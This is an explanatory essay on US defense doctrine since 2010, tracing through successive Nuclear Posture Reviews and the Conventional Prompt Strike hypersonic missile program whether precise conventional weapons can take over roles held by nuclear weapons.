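# Conventional weapons in place of nuclear ones: what US defense doctrine has said since 2010

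## What it means for conventional weapons to take over a nuclear role

Since 1945 the United States has kept nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack on itself, to protect allies who might lose a conventional war, and to destroy targets that other weapons could not reach or break. Conventional weapons (bombs, missiles, tanks and drones that carry no nuclear, chemical or biological charge) have become far more accurate since then, and strategists have long asked whether they could do some of those jobs instead. The idea has been part of official US doctrine since 2010, and administrations have drawn on it to explain what their nuclear weapons are for. It motivated Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an effort to build non-nuclear weapons that could hit a target anywhere on Earth within about an hour. The Third Offset, a strategy of 2014 to 2017 for restoring American conventional superiority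 chiefly through AI and autonomy, reflected a related hope.

Officials have used much the same words for quite different changes, so the terms need sorting out first.

### The Nuclear Posture Review

A Nuclear Posture Review is an administration's formal statement of what its nuclear weapons are for and which forces it needs. The Pentagon's *2010 Nuclear Posture Review Fact Sheet* gives such a review a horizon of five to ten years. According to Sarah Diehl's *U.S. Nuclear Posture Reviews*, the Pentagon leads the work and the Departments of State and Energy contribute. Congress ordered the 2010 review in a 2008 defense law. The first subject listed in the *Authorizing Legislation* is the role of nuclear forces in military strategy, planning and programming. The Senate's text of the bill also included the part that missile defenses and conventional strike forces play "in determining the role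 and size of nuclear forces". Legislators had therefore asked about conventional substitutes two years before the Obama administration published its review.

Nuclear posture reviews have no fixed schedule. Each new president from Bill Clinton to Joe Biden carried one out, though Congress required only two, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things Everyone Should Know About the Nuclear Posture Review*. The second Trump administration instead chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review," Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said in August 2026 that the public would not see it, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

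A nuclear posture review is part of declaratory policy, which is what a government says in public about when it would use nuclear weapons. The Strategy Bridge's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons in National Security*, an analysis of the 2010 review, calls it the closest thing the country has to a national nuclear strategy, though not actually one. War plans are shaped by separate employment guidance, which the president and the Pentagon give to Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. Most of that guidance is secret, and a public pledge does not automatically change the war plans.

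### Role, reliance and size

A nuclear role is a task assigned to nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, in *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), listed three from the Biden administration's review: to deter strategic attacks, to assure allies and partners, and to achieve US objectives if deterrence fails. Each role covers a wide range of cases. Deterring strategic attacks, for example, includes deterring both a nuclear strike on Chicago and a biological attack on an ally, but conventional forces might plausibly replace nuclear weapons in one case and not the other.

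"Reliance", the looser word, is best understood as how much worse the country would manage its tasks without nuclear weapons. A government can reduce its reliance by giving up a task, for instance by dropping a promise to defend another country, or by finding another way to do it. Conventional weapons are relevant only to the second option.

Neither word refers to the number of warheads, although officials often treat them as if they did. The 2010 review cited a 75 percent fall in deployed strategic weapons since the end of the Cold War as evidence that nuclear weapons already had a "more circumscribed" role, according to The Strategy Bridge. The fall does not establish this, because an arsenal can shrink while its task stays the same. In *Forging a Path to a Post-Nuclear U.S. Military*, the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich (1997) thought it unlikely that a state with a handful of bombs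 would see the American deterrent differently at 3,500 warheads than at 7,000.

Conversely, a role can disappear while the warheads stay for other reasons. Krepinevich cited a *Washington Post* report that the Clinton administration privately considered 3,500 strategic warheads more than any plausible list of targets required. The administration still would not go lower unless Russia did. Parity with Russia set the number, so a better conventional bomb would not have lowered it.

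A claim that the role of nuclear weapons has shrunk is difficult to check. The Strategy Bridge argues that if neither the war plans nor the forces change, it is hard to see what "role" means beyond the declaration itself.

### The declared role, the target and the region

Conventional weapons can replace nuclear ones at three levels, and success at one does not guarantee it at the others.

The declared role of nuclear weapons is the list of threats that the government publicly says they deter. The list was long in 2001, when the George W. Bush administration's review reportedly included weapons of mass destruction and "large-scale conventional military force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*. Substitution at this level means removing a threat from the list because conventional forces now deter it well enough. The most complete version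 is a "sole purpose" policy, under which nuclear weapons exist only to deter, or respond to, nuclear attack. The 2010 review made that policy an objective, but no administration has adopted it.

Planners assign specific weapons to specific targets, such as a bunker, an airfield or a command post. An attack on an opponent's nuclear forces is called counterforce. For an individual target, substitution means that planners assign a conventional weapon and remove the nuclear warhead from the plan.

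The regional balance concerns whether American and allied forces as a whole could stop an invasion without nuclear weapons. If they could, and the invader knew it, the result would be conventional deterrence, which means preventing an attack by using non-nuclear forces to make it likely to fail or too damaging to the attacker. The balance matters to many countries because the United States practices extended deterrence, a promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. That promise covers more than 30 allies and partners, according to a Congressional Research Service study that Chomsky summarizes in *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*. It came to include nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when Washington doubted that conventional forces alone could hold off the Soviet army.

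### Substitution and supplement

At each of these levels, a new conventional weapon can be a substitute, which takes over the role so that the nuclear weapon is no longer needed for it, or a supplement, which adds an option while the nuclear weapon keeps its role. What happens to the nuclear weapon once the conventional one arrives shows which it is.

Krepinevich proposed a partial substitution. He wanted to replace the traditional triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines with a new one of long-range conventional strike, electronic strike and a "residual" nuclear force. The Biden administration's "integrated deterrence", its term for planning nuclear, conventional, space, cyber and allied means together, seems closer to a supplement. According to the Congressional Research Service, it adds suitable non-nuclear capabilities for particular threats and keeps the nuclear roles in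 place.

Official language often blurs the difference between strengthening conventional weapons and reducing the role of nuclear ones. In the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Strategy* (2013), President Obama directed the Pentagon to do both in a single instruction, but the Pentagon could do the first without the second. Similarly, the U.S. Code (2013) requires a report on changes to nuclear employment strategy to cover any increased reliance on conventional or non-nuclear global strike, but that reliance could increase whether or not the role of nuclear weapons shrinks.

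Conventional weapons can matter a great deal even when they only supplement nuclear ones, because a president who has a conventional option may never use the nuclear one. But as long as the nuclear option remains in the plan, nuclear weapons keep their role, though they are less likely to be used.

### Paul Nitze's case

Paul Nitze was an unlikely early proponent of the argument that conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones, and he put it bluntly. He had led the drafting of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that called for a large American military build-up, and negotiated arms agreements with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, relates how the Gulf War of 1991 changed his view of nuclear weapons. Precision weapons had taken apart Iraq's command network, and nuclear weapons had played no part in the victory. In the *Washington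 Post* in January 1994, Nitze suggested that nuclear weapons might become "largely obsolete for the most practical and fundamental strategic missions".

He hedged this heavily, writing that the United States should keep a secure and widely dispersed nuclear arsenal until it could be sure that other countries' weapons posed no threat. He wanted research to close the gap between the destructive power of an arsenal like Russia's and what American conventional weapons could do. He took the Gulf War as evidence that conventional weapons could deter regional aggressors such as Iraq or North Korea, but thought it was still unclear whether China and Russia had drawn the same conclusion.

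Five years later, Nitze (1999) wrote without those hedges in *A Threat Mostly To Ourselves*, published in the *New York Times*, that he saw "no compelling reason" why the United States should not give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. His main argument was that American weapons could now land within three feet of the aim point, close enough for the modern equivalent of a stick of dynamite to destroy an object on or near the earth's surface. If conventional weapons could meet the country's objectives, the nuclear arsenal had no purpose left. He added that he could think of no case in which using it would be wise, even in retaliation, because striking any target would kill many innocent people. If a hostile state was close to using a nuclear weapon, he wanted the United States to destroy that state's nuclear capability first, with conventional weapons.

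Nitze gave a reason to think that conventional weapons could destroy the same targets as nuclear weapons. But in 1999 he gave no reason to think that they would frighten opponents as much or make allies feel as safe, and he did not discuss how Russia might react. The argument for replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones has to address these points too.

### Four premises

The case for replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones in a given role rests on four claims: (1) conventional forces can produce the effect the role requires; (2) opponents believe that these forces can do so and that the United States would use them; (3) allies believe the same; and (4) rivals do not respond by relying more on their own nuclear weapons.

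The claim about effect is the easiest to test. Krepinevich pointed out that the US Eighth Air Force struck roughly 50 strategic targets in Germany in all of 1943, while coalition aircraft struck more than three times as many on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, about a thousandfold rise in the daily rate. Guided weapons made up barely 7 percent of the munitions in that campaign, which left room to use more of them. But the number of targets struck measures only one kind of effect. Krepinevich expected opponents to bury or harden what they most wanted to keep, as North Korea had done, and he thought nuclear weapons irreplaceable for "assured destruction", the ability to destroy an enemy's homeland in retaliation. A trial or a war would disprove the claim for a particular target if the best conventional weapon left that target working. The collapse of a conventional defense would disprove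 it for that region. Neither result would show whether conventional weapons could take over other nuclear roles.

Advocates of substitution think adversaries find conventional threats more believable than nuclear ones, because an adversary may doubt that an American president would order a nuclear strike over a limited quarrel. Nitze made this point about the Cold War in a 1994 article, writing that nuclear use was never an easy option and that some "troublesome governments" knew it and took advantage. Krepinevich likewise expected adversaries to find a conventional threat more credible because the United States was far more likely to carry it out. But the opponent must also expect the attack to hurt enough, and a government that thinks it can survive a bombing campaign may accept one. The premise that conventional threats can deter would fail if an opponent attacked despite facing adequate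 conventional forces, or if its records showed leaders discounting them. Confirming the premise is much harder, since a deterred attack leaves no evidence. Nitze conceded that nobody will ever be certain what has prevented nuclear use since 1945.

Allies weigh conventional defense differently from Washington because the fighting would take place on their soil. Even if the defense eventually succeeded, the war could ruin an ally's country, so the ally may prefer a threat frightening enough to prevent war. The Biden administration's review connected this concern to the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, extended deterrence serves non-proliferation by removing allies' perceived need for nuclear arsenals of their own. If an ally began building an arsenal, or asked for more American nuclear weapons in its region because it did not trust conventional protection,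 that would be evidence against the premise that conventional weapons can take over a nuclear role. A request for both conventional and nuclear reinforcement would be weaker evidence.

The claim about rivals is the one that American conventional success could undermine. If American conventional forces become unbeatable, a weaker power has good reason to threaten nuclear use, because it cannot win a conventional war. Krepinevich saw this in Russian doctrine in the 1990s, which relied more on nuclear forces as the country's army decayed, and he expected less advanced militaries to keep seeing nuclear weapons as a cheap counter to conventional strikes. The United States would then need its own nuclear weapons to deter a threat that its conventional strength had provoked. Disproving the claim would require evidence that a rival expanded the role of its nuclear weapons because of American conventional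 power. Growth in the rival's arsenal would not be enough, since a state may build warheads for prestige or out of fear of another country. The Russian example is mixed evidence, because Moscow was reacting to its own decline as well as to American superiority.

### A chemical attack, a missile silo and an invasion

In 2010 the Obama administration promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and meet their obligations under it. The Strategy Bridge notes that the administration justified this promise partly by improvements in conventional forces and missile defenses. If such a state attacked American troops with nerve gas, the declared US response would therefore be conventional. Deterrence then depends mostly on whether the state's leaders fear a conventional response enough not to use the gas.

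The war plans may differ from the declared policy. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, says that strike plans against regional adversaries with weapons of mass destruction entered the strategic war plan in 2003. In another commentary on the 2010 review, the Federation asked whether a country that honored the treaty could still be a nuclear target because it had chemical or biological weapons. If it could, conventional weapons would have replaced nuclear ones in declared policy but not in targeting.

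Missile silos show most clearly how the target affects whether a conventional weapon can replace a nuclear one. American planners have aimed at silos for "damage limitation", which the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) describes as preventing enemy nuclear forces from retaliating effectively after an American first strike. Nitze's point about a stick of dynamite does not help much with silos. A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground under a heavy door. A nuclear warhead can miss by some distance and still crush it, but a conventional one has to hit the door or the shaft itself. It also has to arrive before the missile leaves, and against a large opponent the attacker would need enough weapons to hit hundreds of silos at once.

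Whether a conventional weapon can take over the task of destroying a missile silo depends mostly on engineering and hardly at all on allied opinion. The rival's reaction also matters, because a government that fears losing its missiles to a non-nuclear strike has a reason to build more of them or launch them sooner. If planners assigned a conventional weapon to the silo but kept a nuclear warhead in reserve for it, the conventional weapon would supplement the nuclear one rather than replace it, however well it worked.

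An armored invasion of an ally tests all four premises. Conventional forces must halt the tanks, and do so before they overrun the ally. The invader must expect this beforehand, and the ally must trust it enough not to want a bomb of its own. Even if all of this holds and the invasion stalls, the losing side may turn to tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and often lower yields and are meant for use within a region. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Biden administration's planners warned that some adversaries might threaten nuclear escalation to end a conventional war on favorable terms. The planners wanted flexible American nuclear forces to deter it. Conventional forces would have taken over the job of stopping the tanks, but the US would still rely on nuclear weapons to deter the losing side from nuclear escalation.

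## Declared policy in the Nuclear Posture Reviews and the 2026 review

The Obama administration made the strongest official claim for conventional weapons in its Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010. It wrote that American "conventional military preeminence", along with better missile defenses and better ways of coping with chemical and biological attack, had significantly reduced the role of nuclear weapons in deterring non-nuclear attacks. The administration pledged to keep strengthening its conventional forces and to reduce that role further.

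This claim applied only to non-nuclear attacks. Deterring nuclear attack remained the "fundamental role" of the arsenal for as long as nuclear weapons exist. The claim also combined two causes of the decline. By 2010 the Soviet army that American nuclear weapons had helped to hold off no longer existed, so part of the decline would have happened even if American conventional weapons had not improved since 1980. The administration did not try to estimate how large that part was, which matters because such a threat could return.

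### The 2010 promise and its exceptions

The most concrete substitution of conventional for nuclear weapons in any of the reviews is Obama's promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states in good standing with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if they attacked with chemical or biological weapons. The administration instead threatened such an attacker with "a devastating conventional military response" and said it would hold the attacker's leaders and commanders to account. It reserved the right to adjust the promise if the danger from biological weapons grew.

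The administration excluded states that broke their treaty obligations from the promise because it wanted to reward compliance. Conventional strength does not explain the exclusion. Iran, the obvious candidate in 2010, was no harder for American bombers to punish than a similar country that had kept its obligations.

For countries outside the promise, including Russia, China and North Korea, the administration still allowed for "a narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Officials had disagreed over this, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Some wanted to limit the role of nuclear weapons to deterring attacks by nuclear-armed states, while others wanted them to remain an option for preventing chemical and biological attacks. The administration adopted the first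 group's position, known as "sole purpose", only as an objective.

The Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR* criticizes such qualifications as unnecessary and suggests that a North Korean attack was one of the contingencies they were meant to cover. If so, the administration had a stronger case than its critics allowed, because Seoul is within artillery range of the border and could be devastated even if its defenders won the war.

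Hugh White, an Australian strategist, objected that the 2010 policy assumed American conventional superiority would last. If that superiority had made it safe to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, losing it would be a reason to expand that role again.

The United States retired one nuclear weapon under the 2010 review, the nuclear version of the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile. The administration called it redundant because nuclear weapons on bombers, fighters and long-range missiles could do the same job, and conventional weapons had little to do with the decision.

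### "Not a substitute": the 2013 guidance

In June 2013 Obama extended the idea from declared policy to war planning. He directed the Pentagon to plan deliberately for non-nuclear strikes, assess which objectives they could achieve, and propose ways to make those objectives achievable. The Pentagon's public report on the guidance states that non-nuclear strike options are "not a substitute for nuclear weapons", although planning for them is a central part of reducing the role of nuclear weapons.

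Both halves of that sentence can be true of a conventional weapon that supplements nuclear ones, because it makes nuclear use less likely but leaves the nuclear weapon in the plan.

Obama also repeated the aim of sole purpose without adopting it. Boyle (2013), in *Obama Backs First-Strike Nuclear War as U.S. Policy*, took the report's admission that "we cannot adopt such a policy today" as proof that the administration did not believe in nuclear deterrence. That goes too far, since a government can also use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear attacks. But the admission does show that three years of conventional improvement had not been enough for the administration to adopt sole purpose, which the 2010 review had also left as a goal.

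The size of the deployed arsenal changed even less than declared policy. New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The arms control analyst Kingston Reif recounts that Obama announced in Berlin that the United States could safely go up to a third below that limit, to a little over 1,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* notes that the guidance allowed such reductions but directed no change to the deployed forces. Like Clinton, Obama wanted to make further cuts only if Russia did too, and no agreement followed.

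The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* judged that the guidance made "relatively small adjustments", partly in response to better non-nuclear capabilities, and otherwise reaffirmed decades-old principles of nuclear planning. That seems fair, since the new order on conventional options only required studying them.

### The Trump administration's denial of 2018

In its 2018 review, the first Trump administration rejected the reasoning behind the 2010 claim. It wrote that non-nuclear forces play essential roles in deterrence but "do not provide comparable deterrence effects", citing the great-power wars that conventional deterrence had failed to prevent before nuclear weapons existed. It added that conventional forces alone were "inadequate to assure many allies", and that the nuclear guarantee also kept those allies from building nuclear weapons.

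The wars of 1914 and 1939 show that conventional forces can fail to deter a great power, with enormous losses. They are weaker evidence about deterring a small state from using nerve gas, the case in which Obama had actually substituted conventional threats for nuclear ones. The Trump administration kept the promise to non-nuclear states in good standing, although it reserved the right to adjust it as new means of non-nuclear strategic attack spread. The argument about allies is stronger, because only the allies can judge what reassures them. However, an ally that pays little for American protection has every reason to ask for every kind available.

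The biggest change in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review was to the list of attacks that nuclear weapons might answer. The United States would still consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", but the review now explained that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces or on the systems that command them and warn of an incoming strike. The 2010 review, by contrast, had presented the role of nuclear weapons in answering non-nuclear attacks as a remnant that would shrink.

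The administration then ordered a lower-yield warhead, the W76-2, for the Trident submarine missile, and a new nuclear cruise missile to replace the Navy's retired nuclear Tomahawk. It also called for closer integration of nuclear and non-nuclear planning, a phrase that every later administration has used in some form. In 2018 it meant preparing conventional forces to operate alongside nuclear ones, and even under nuclear attack, but no one presented it as a way to need fewer nuclear weapons.

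### Integrated deterrence in 2022 and 2024

Joe Biden endorsed sole purpose as a candidate. The Trump administration argued against it at length in its 2020 report on nuclear employment. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration considered both sole purpose and no first use (a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first). It rejected both, saying they carried "an unacceptable level of risk", but kept sole purpose as a goal.

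The reason given in the 2022 review was that competitors were fielding non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage to the United States and its allies, some of whom were especially vulnerable. American conventional strength had been the argument for a smaller nuclear role in 2010, but by 2022 other countries' non-nuclear strength had become an argument for keeping that role as it was. White's objection had anticipated this, although the Biden administration did not concede that the United States had lost its overall conventional lead, and it was considering cyber and other means as well as missiles and ships.

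The administration wrote that non-nuclear capabilities "may be able to complement nuclear forces" in plans for strategic deterrence, with a credible nuclear deterrent behind them. This wording presents them as a possible supplement to nuclear forces rather than a replacement.

The administration did cancel the Navy's new cruise missile, decide to retire the B83, the largest bomb in the arsenal, and stop listing a hedge against an uncertain future as a formal role of nuclear weapons. Congress kept the cruise missile alive. Leonor Tomero, a former Pentagon official who had worked on the review, and the Federation of American Scientists both concluded that it had done little to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that favors a larger arsenal, objected that reducing that role was the wrong aim in the face of Russia and China. These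 criticisms are compatible, since Tomero and the Federation were assessing what had changed, while the Institute was criticizing the aim. Tomero and the Federation have the stronger case on what had changed, because no conventional weapon replaced either the missile or the bomb, and non-nuclear attacks stayed on the list.

Biden's 2024 employment guidance takes the same position. Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, compared the public report on the guidance with the 2013 and 2020 reports. All three called for some joint planning of nuclear and non-nuclear forces, but the 2024 report did not take up Obama's aspiration to rely more on conventional forces for strikes. Even more than the 2020 report, it portrayed conventional forces as supporting the "nuclear deterrence mission". It also claimed a "greater emphasis" on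 non-nuclear capabilities and was more direct in requiring changes to nuclear plans. Those plans may not have changed, however, because Biden reportedly issued the guidance in April 2024 and the Pentagon released its report in November, after the election, so his officials had little time left to oversee the revisions.

Biden also required forces that could deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, and told the Pentagon to keep checking whether the arsenal needed to change in size or kind. Mount and Kristensen thought the text would probably do more to increase reliance on nuclear weapons than to reduce it.

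### Colby, Correll and the review of 2026

The second Trump administration has published nothing comparable. Its nuclear strategy review, announced in March 2026, was still unpublished in early December. The administration must by law send Congress a summary of any changes to employment guidance 60 days before they take effect. For now, the evidence consists of officials' speeches and testimony and an NBC News story of August 5.

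Liang reports that Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee in the spring that the review would examine the "two-peer problem" of facing Russia and China together and whether the United States had enough weapons. By August the emphasis had moved to regional wars. The thinking of Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, is the clearest guide to why.

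In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (May 2026), Colby told officers at the National War College that American forces should deny an aggressor the ability to seize and hold an ally's key territory. Conventional forces could do this by stopping the invaders from arriving, containing those who landed, or cutting off their supplies. He preferred this to punishing the aggressor, because punishment does not remove troops from captured land and invites painful retaliation against Americans. A contest in enduring pain also tends to favor the side that cares more, which in a war near China would probably be China.

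Colby argued that if denial works, the aggressor must either accept failure or escalate. If denial fails, "the burden of escalation shifts onto us", and an American president must either accept defeat or make a dangerous attempt to reverse it. By this argument, a good conventional defense spares the United States from having to consider using nuclear weapons first. This is close to substituting conventional weapons for nuclear ones within a region, and it is about as strong a case for conventional forces as any official has made since 2010.

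But the United States may want limited nuclear options whether a conventional defense succeeds or fails, either to reply proportionately if the frustrated attacker turns to nuclear weapons or to make up for the failure. In Omaha on August 5, Colby asked for "credible, rational nuclear options", according to the Arms Control Association (2026). He said he worried less about a mass attack on the United States than about a regional conventional war in which somebody used a nuclear weapon locally. He argued that a threat to respond with an all-out strike might not be believable because the president might refuse to carry it out.

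It remains unclear which of the two outcomes the new weapons would be for. In September testimony to the Senate, published in Klippenstein (2026), *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Colby spoke of options for "deterring or responding effectively to a nuclear contingency", which suggests answering an opponent's nuclear use. His writings from outside government suggest a broader role. According to the Arms Control Association, he predicted in 2014 that Washington might rely on nuclear weapons to compensate for conventional inferiority, and in 2022 he and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defense industry. The 2014 statement was only a forecast, and officials do not always carry their old recommendations into office. Colby and Adm. Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, both said in August that declaratory policy would stay the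 same, but that policy already allows nuclear first use in answer to some non-nuclear attacks, so keeping it does not settle the question.

Correll treats conventional and nuclear forces as parts of one range. In testimony reported by The Washington Times (2025), he listed "integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities" among what was needed to deter China, Russia and North Korea, along with more capable theater nuclear forces. In August he described "escalation maneuver", a range of options from non-kinetic means (which disable without physical destruction) through conventional strikes to a limited nuclear exchange and beyond, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). He argued that a greater variety of launchers in a region would make an opponent less sure what was there, and so less willing to use a nuclear weapon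 first.

Wirtz and Larsen (2026), in *Back to the Future*, set out the dispute over conventional-nuclear integration. Supporters expect a unified strategy to strengthen deterrence and reassure allies. Critics fear entanglement, in which overlapping conventional and nuclear systems lead to miscalculation or accidental escalation. An opponent who cannot tell which launchers are nuclear may hold back, as Correll hopes, or may mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. In Correll's scheme, conventional weapons add steps below nuclear use but do not replace nuclear weapons in any task.

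The review may still shrink one nuclear role, damage limitation, which is the reason for targeting missile silos. NBC reported that the review would play down this role, though the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) notes that Colby does not necessarily want to eliminate it. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Breaking Defense that the administration was putting off the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at once. Nobody has suggested that conventional weapons take over the role, so if it shrank, the United States would be giving up part of it.

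The plan has opponents on two sides. Advocates of strategic superiority hold that a country's threats of limited nuclear use are believable only if it would also win at higher levels of escalation. Donlevy (2026), in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, doubts that anyone can keep a nuclear exchange limited, and notes that Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping had just reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". No nuclear exchange has tested either view. That uncertainty is a stronger argument against planning to use a nuclear weapon first than against having a limited reply ready.

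### Warheads and programs in 2026

The Obama administration disclosed in 2010 that the American stockpile had held 5,113 warheads in autumn 2009. Donlevy puts it at about 4,000 now, a drop of about a fifth, compared with roughly the same number for Russia and about 620 for China. But New START, which capped deployed warheads, expired on February 5, 2026, and by August Washington and Moscow were not in contact about nuclear arms control, according to a Russian official. Congress has already funded the reopening of missile tubes on the Ohio-class submarines and ordered a plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles.

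The United States is adding more kinds of shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Navy plans to field its nuclear cruise missile by 2032, the Arms Control Association reports, and the Air Force's new air-launched cruise missile is entering full-scale production. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to authorize two more theater weapons, one air-launched and one ground-launched. These would add to the existing W76-2 warhead and B61-12 bomb.

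Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on November 24 to oppose the plans. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes their argument that weapons leaders perceive as more "usable" would only increase the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war. According to Karaiosifidis (2026) in the Greek aviation magazine *Ptisi*, the senators asked which systems the Pentagon was considering, where it might base them and what studies showed that escalation could be controlled, and requested written answers by December 15.

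## Replacing a nuclear warhead on a target: Conventional Prompt Global Strike

The plan to aim conventional missiles at targets once assigned to nuclear ones predates Obama's claims for it. The George W. Bush administration's 2001 Nuclear Posture Review proposed a "new triad", which put long-range nuclear missiles and precise conventional weapons into a single category called "offensive strike". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021), the administration argued that a president with more conventional options in a crisis would be less likely to use a nuclear weapon.

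In 2003 the Pentagon made the idea a military requirement. The Air Force wanted to plan and carry out a conventional strike anywhere on Earth in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks, even where the United States had no bases. The requirement fit the situation in Afghanistan in 2001, when American forces needed weeks to find bases and move ships into the region before they could attack al-Qaeda's camps.

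General James Cartwright, who headed Strategic Command from 2004 to 2007, wanted such weapons to replace nuclear ones on some targets. He told the Senate in 2005 that planners could choose conventional weapons for some categories of target, and he sought a study of what share of the war plan's targets those categories might cover. An industry analyst then estimated that conventional weapons could attack 10 to 30 percent of the targets, a figure sometimes misattributed to Cartwright. The Pentagon never committed itself to removing that many nuclear warheads from the plan.

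### Conventional warheads on Trident submarines

The Navy offered the quickest way to meet the requirement. In 2006 it proposed to put conventional warheads on two of the 24 Trident missiles aboard each of 12 submarines. Each conventional missile would carry four warheads, for a total of 96, and the other 22 missiles would stay nuclear. One type of warhead would scatter tungsten rods over an area of up to 3,000 square feet, to wreck a building or part of an airfield, and another would strike hardened structures. Because of where the submarines patrolled, only eight of the conventional missiles would have been available at any time.

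Congress refused to fund conventional warheads for Trident missiles in two successive budgets. Members of both armed services committees feared that Russia would mistake the launch of a conventional Trident from a submarine full of nuclear missiles for the start of a nuclear attack. For fiscal year 2008 Congress moved the money into a common research account and cut it to $100 million, less than half of what the Pentagon had requested. The Senate committee wanted any weapon resulting from the research to be "clearly and unambiguously non-nuclear".

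### Boost-glide weapons and the end of "global"

The Pentagon then concentrated on boost-glide weapons. A rocket carries a glide body to the edge of space and releases it, and the body uses aerodynamic lift to extend its flight and steer toward the target. Gliders can change course, unlike ordinary long-range ballistic missiles, but they are usually called "hypersonic", which means at least five times the speed of sound. The name is misleading because those ballistic missiles fly that fast too.

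Engineers designed the first long-range glider, the HTV-2, to cross 4,100 nautical miles of the Pacific in half an hour. They lost contact with it nine minutes after liftoff in 2010, and a second one crashed into the ocean in 2011. The Army's shorter-range glider flew 2,400 miles from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands in November 2011. Its next test, in 2014, ended four seconds after launch because a protective cover had jammed the booster's steering. A version sized for submarines flew successfully in 2017, and in 2018 the services adopted the Army's design as their common glide body.

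The Pentagon had already dropped "global" from the program's name in 2012, and the weapon is now called Conventional Prompt Strike. The change was a significant concession, because the original requirement was for a weapon that did not depend on forces near the fighting. The missile that remains must be launched from a ship, submarine or truck within a couple of thousand miles of its target.

### The Army's and Navy's missiles in 2026

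The Army and Navy are buying the same missile. The Army calls its version Dark Eagle and launches it from a wheeled vehicle. In November 2026 Lt. Gen. Frank Lozano, the Army's top munitions general, said of the first battery, "It is fully fielded. It is ready to go," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Lozano had said in March that this was a few weeks away. Bloomberg Government's *Army 'Very Close' to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026) contrasted that forecast with Pentagon assessments calling for more testing before deployment. A joint Army-Navy launch from Cape Canaveral succeeded later that month.

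The Navy is further behind. GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the Navy was two years late in preparing its three Zumwalt-class destroyers for the missile. The first firing from USS Zumwalt is due in 2027, and Virginia-class submarines should follow in the early 2030s. *U.S. Navy to Build Hypersonic Weapon Facility at NWS Yorktown* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the Navy is also planning a storage site for the missiles at its Yorktown weapons station.

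Each missile will cost about $67 million. The Navy estimates that its program, which includes 224 missiles, will cost $41 billion over its lifetime, and the Army plans to spend more than $10 billion on 48 missiles and their ground equipment. The factory that supplies both services has a goal of 12 missiles a year but can build six or seven. At that rate, building the Navy's missiles alone would take more than 30 years.

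### How accurate half a ton of explosive must be

A conventional warhead can replace a nuclear one against some targets because a more accurate weapon needs much less explosive power. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the radius. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure is therefore proportional to the cube root of the yield, so doubling that distance takes eight times the yield.

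Suppose a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead, equivalent to 100,000 tons of TNT, lands 100 meters from its target. Half a ton of conventional explosive is 200,000 times weaker. The cube root of 200,000 is about 58, so a conventional warhead of that size must land about 58 times closer, or about 1.7 meters away, to put the same pressure on the target.

None of the early designs was expected to achieve this. The Air Force wanted its first glider to deliver about 1,000 pounds of munitions within 3 meters of the target, but by the same calculation, a weapon landing 3 meters away would need 2.7 tons of explosive. The Navy hoped an improved Trident warhead would land within 10 meters, and a weapon landing that far away would need 100 tons. The accuracy required of today's missile is classified, though GAO says flight tests and simulations show that the missile can meet the minimum requirement.

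Most targets are much softer than this example assumes. If 100 kilotons would wreck a radar station from 2 kilometers away, half a ton would do it from about 34 meters, and that accuracy is readily achievable. The calculation supports the view that conventional weapons could cover some targets in the war plan, but probably not the hardest ones. In its budget request for 2022, the Navy described the mission as striking "soft and medium-hardened targets" deep inland, which are less hardened than missile silos.

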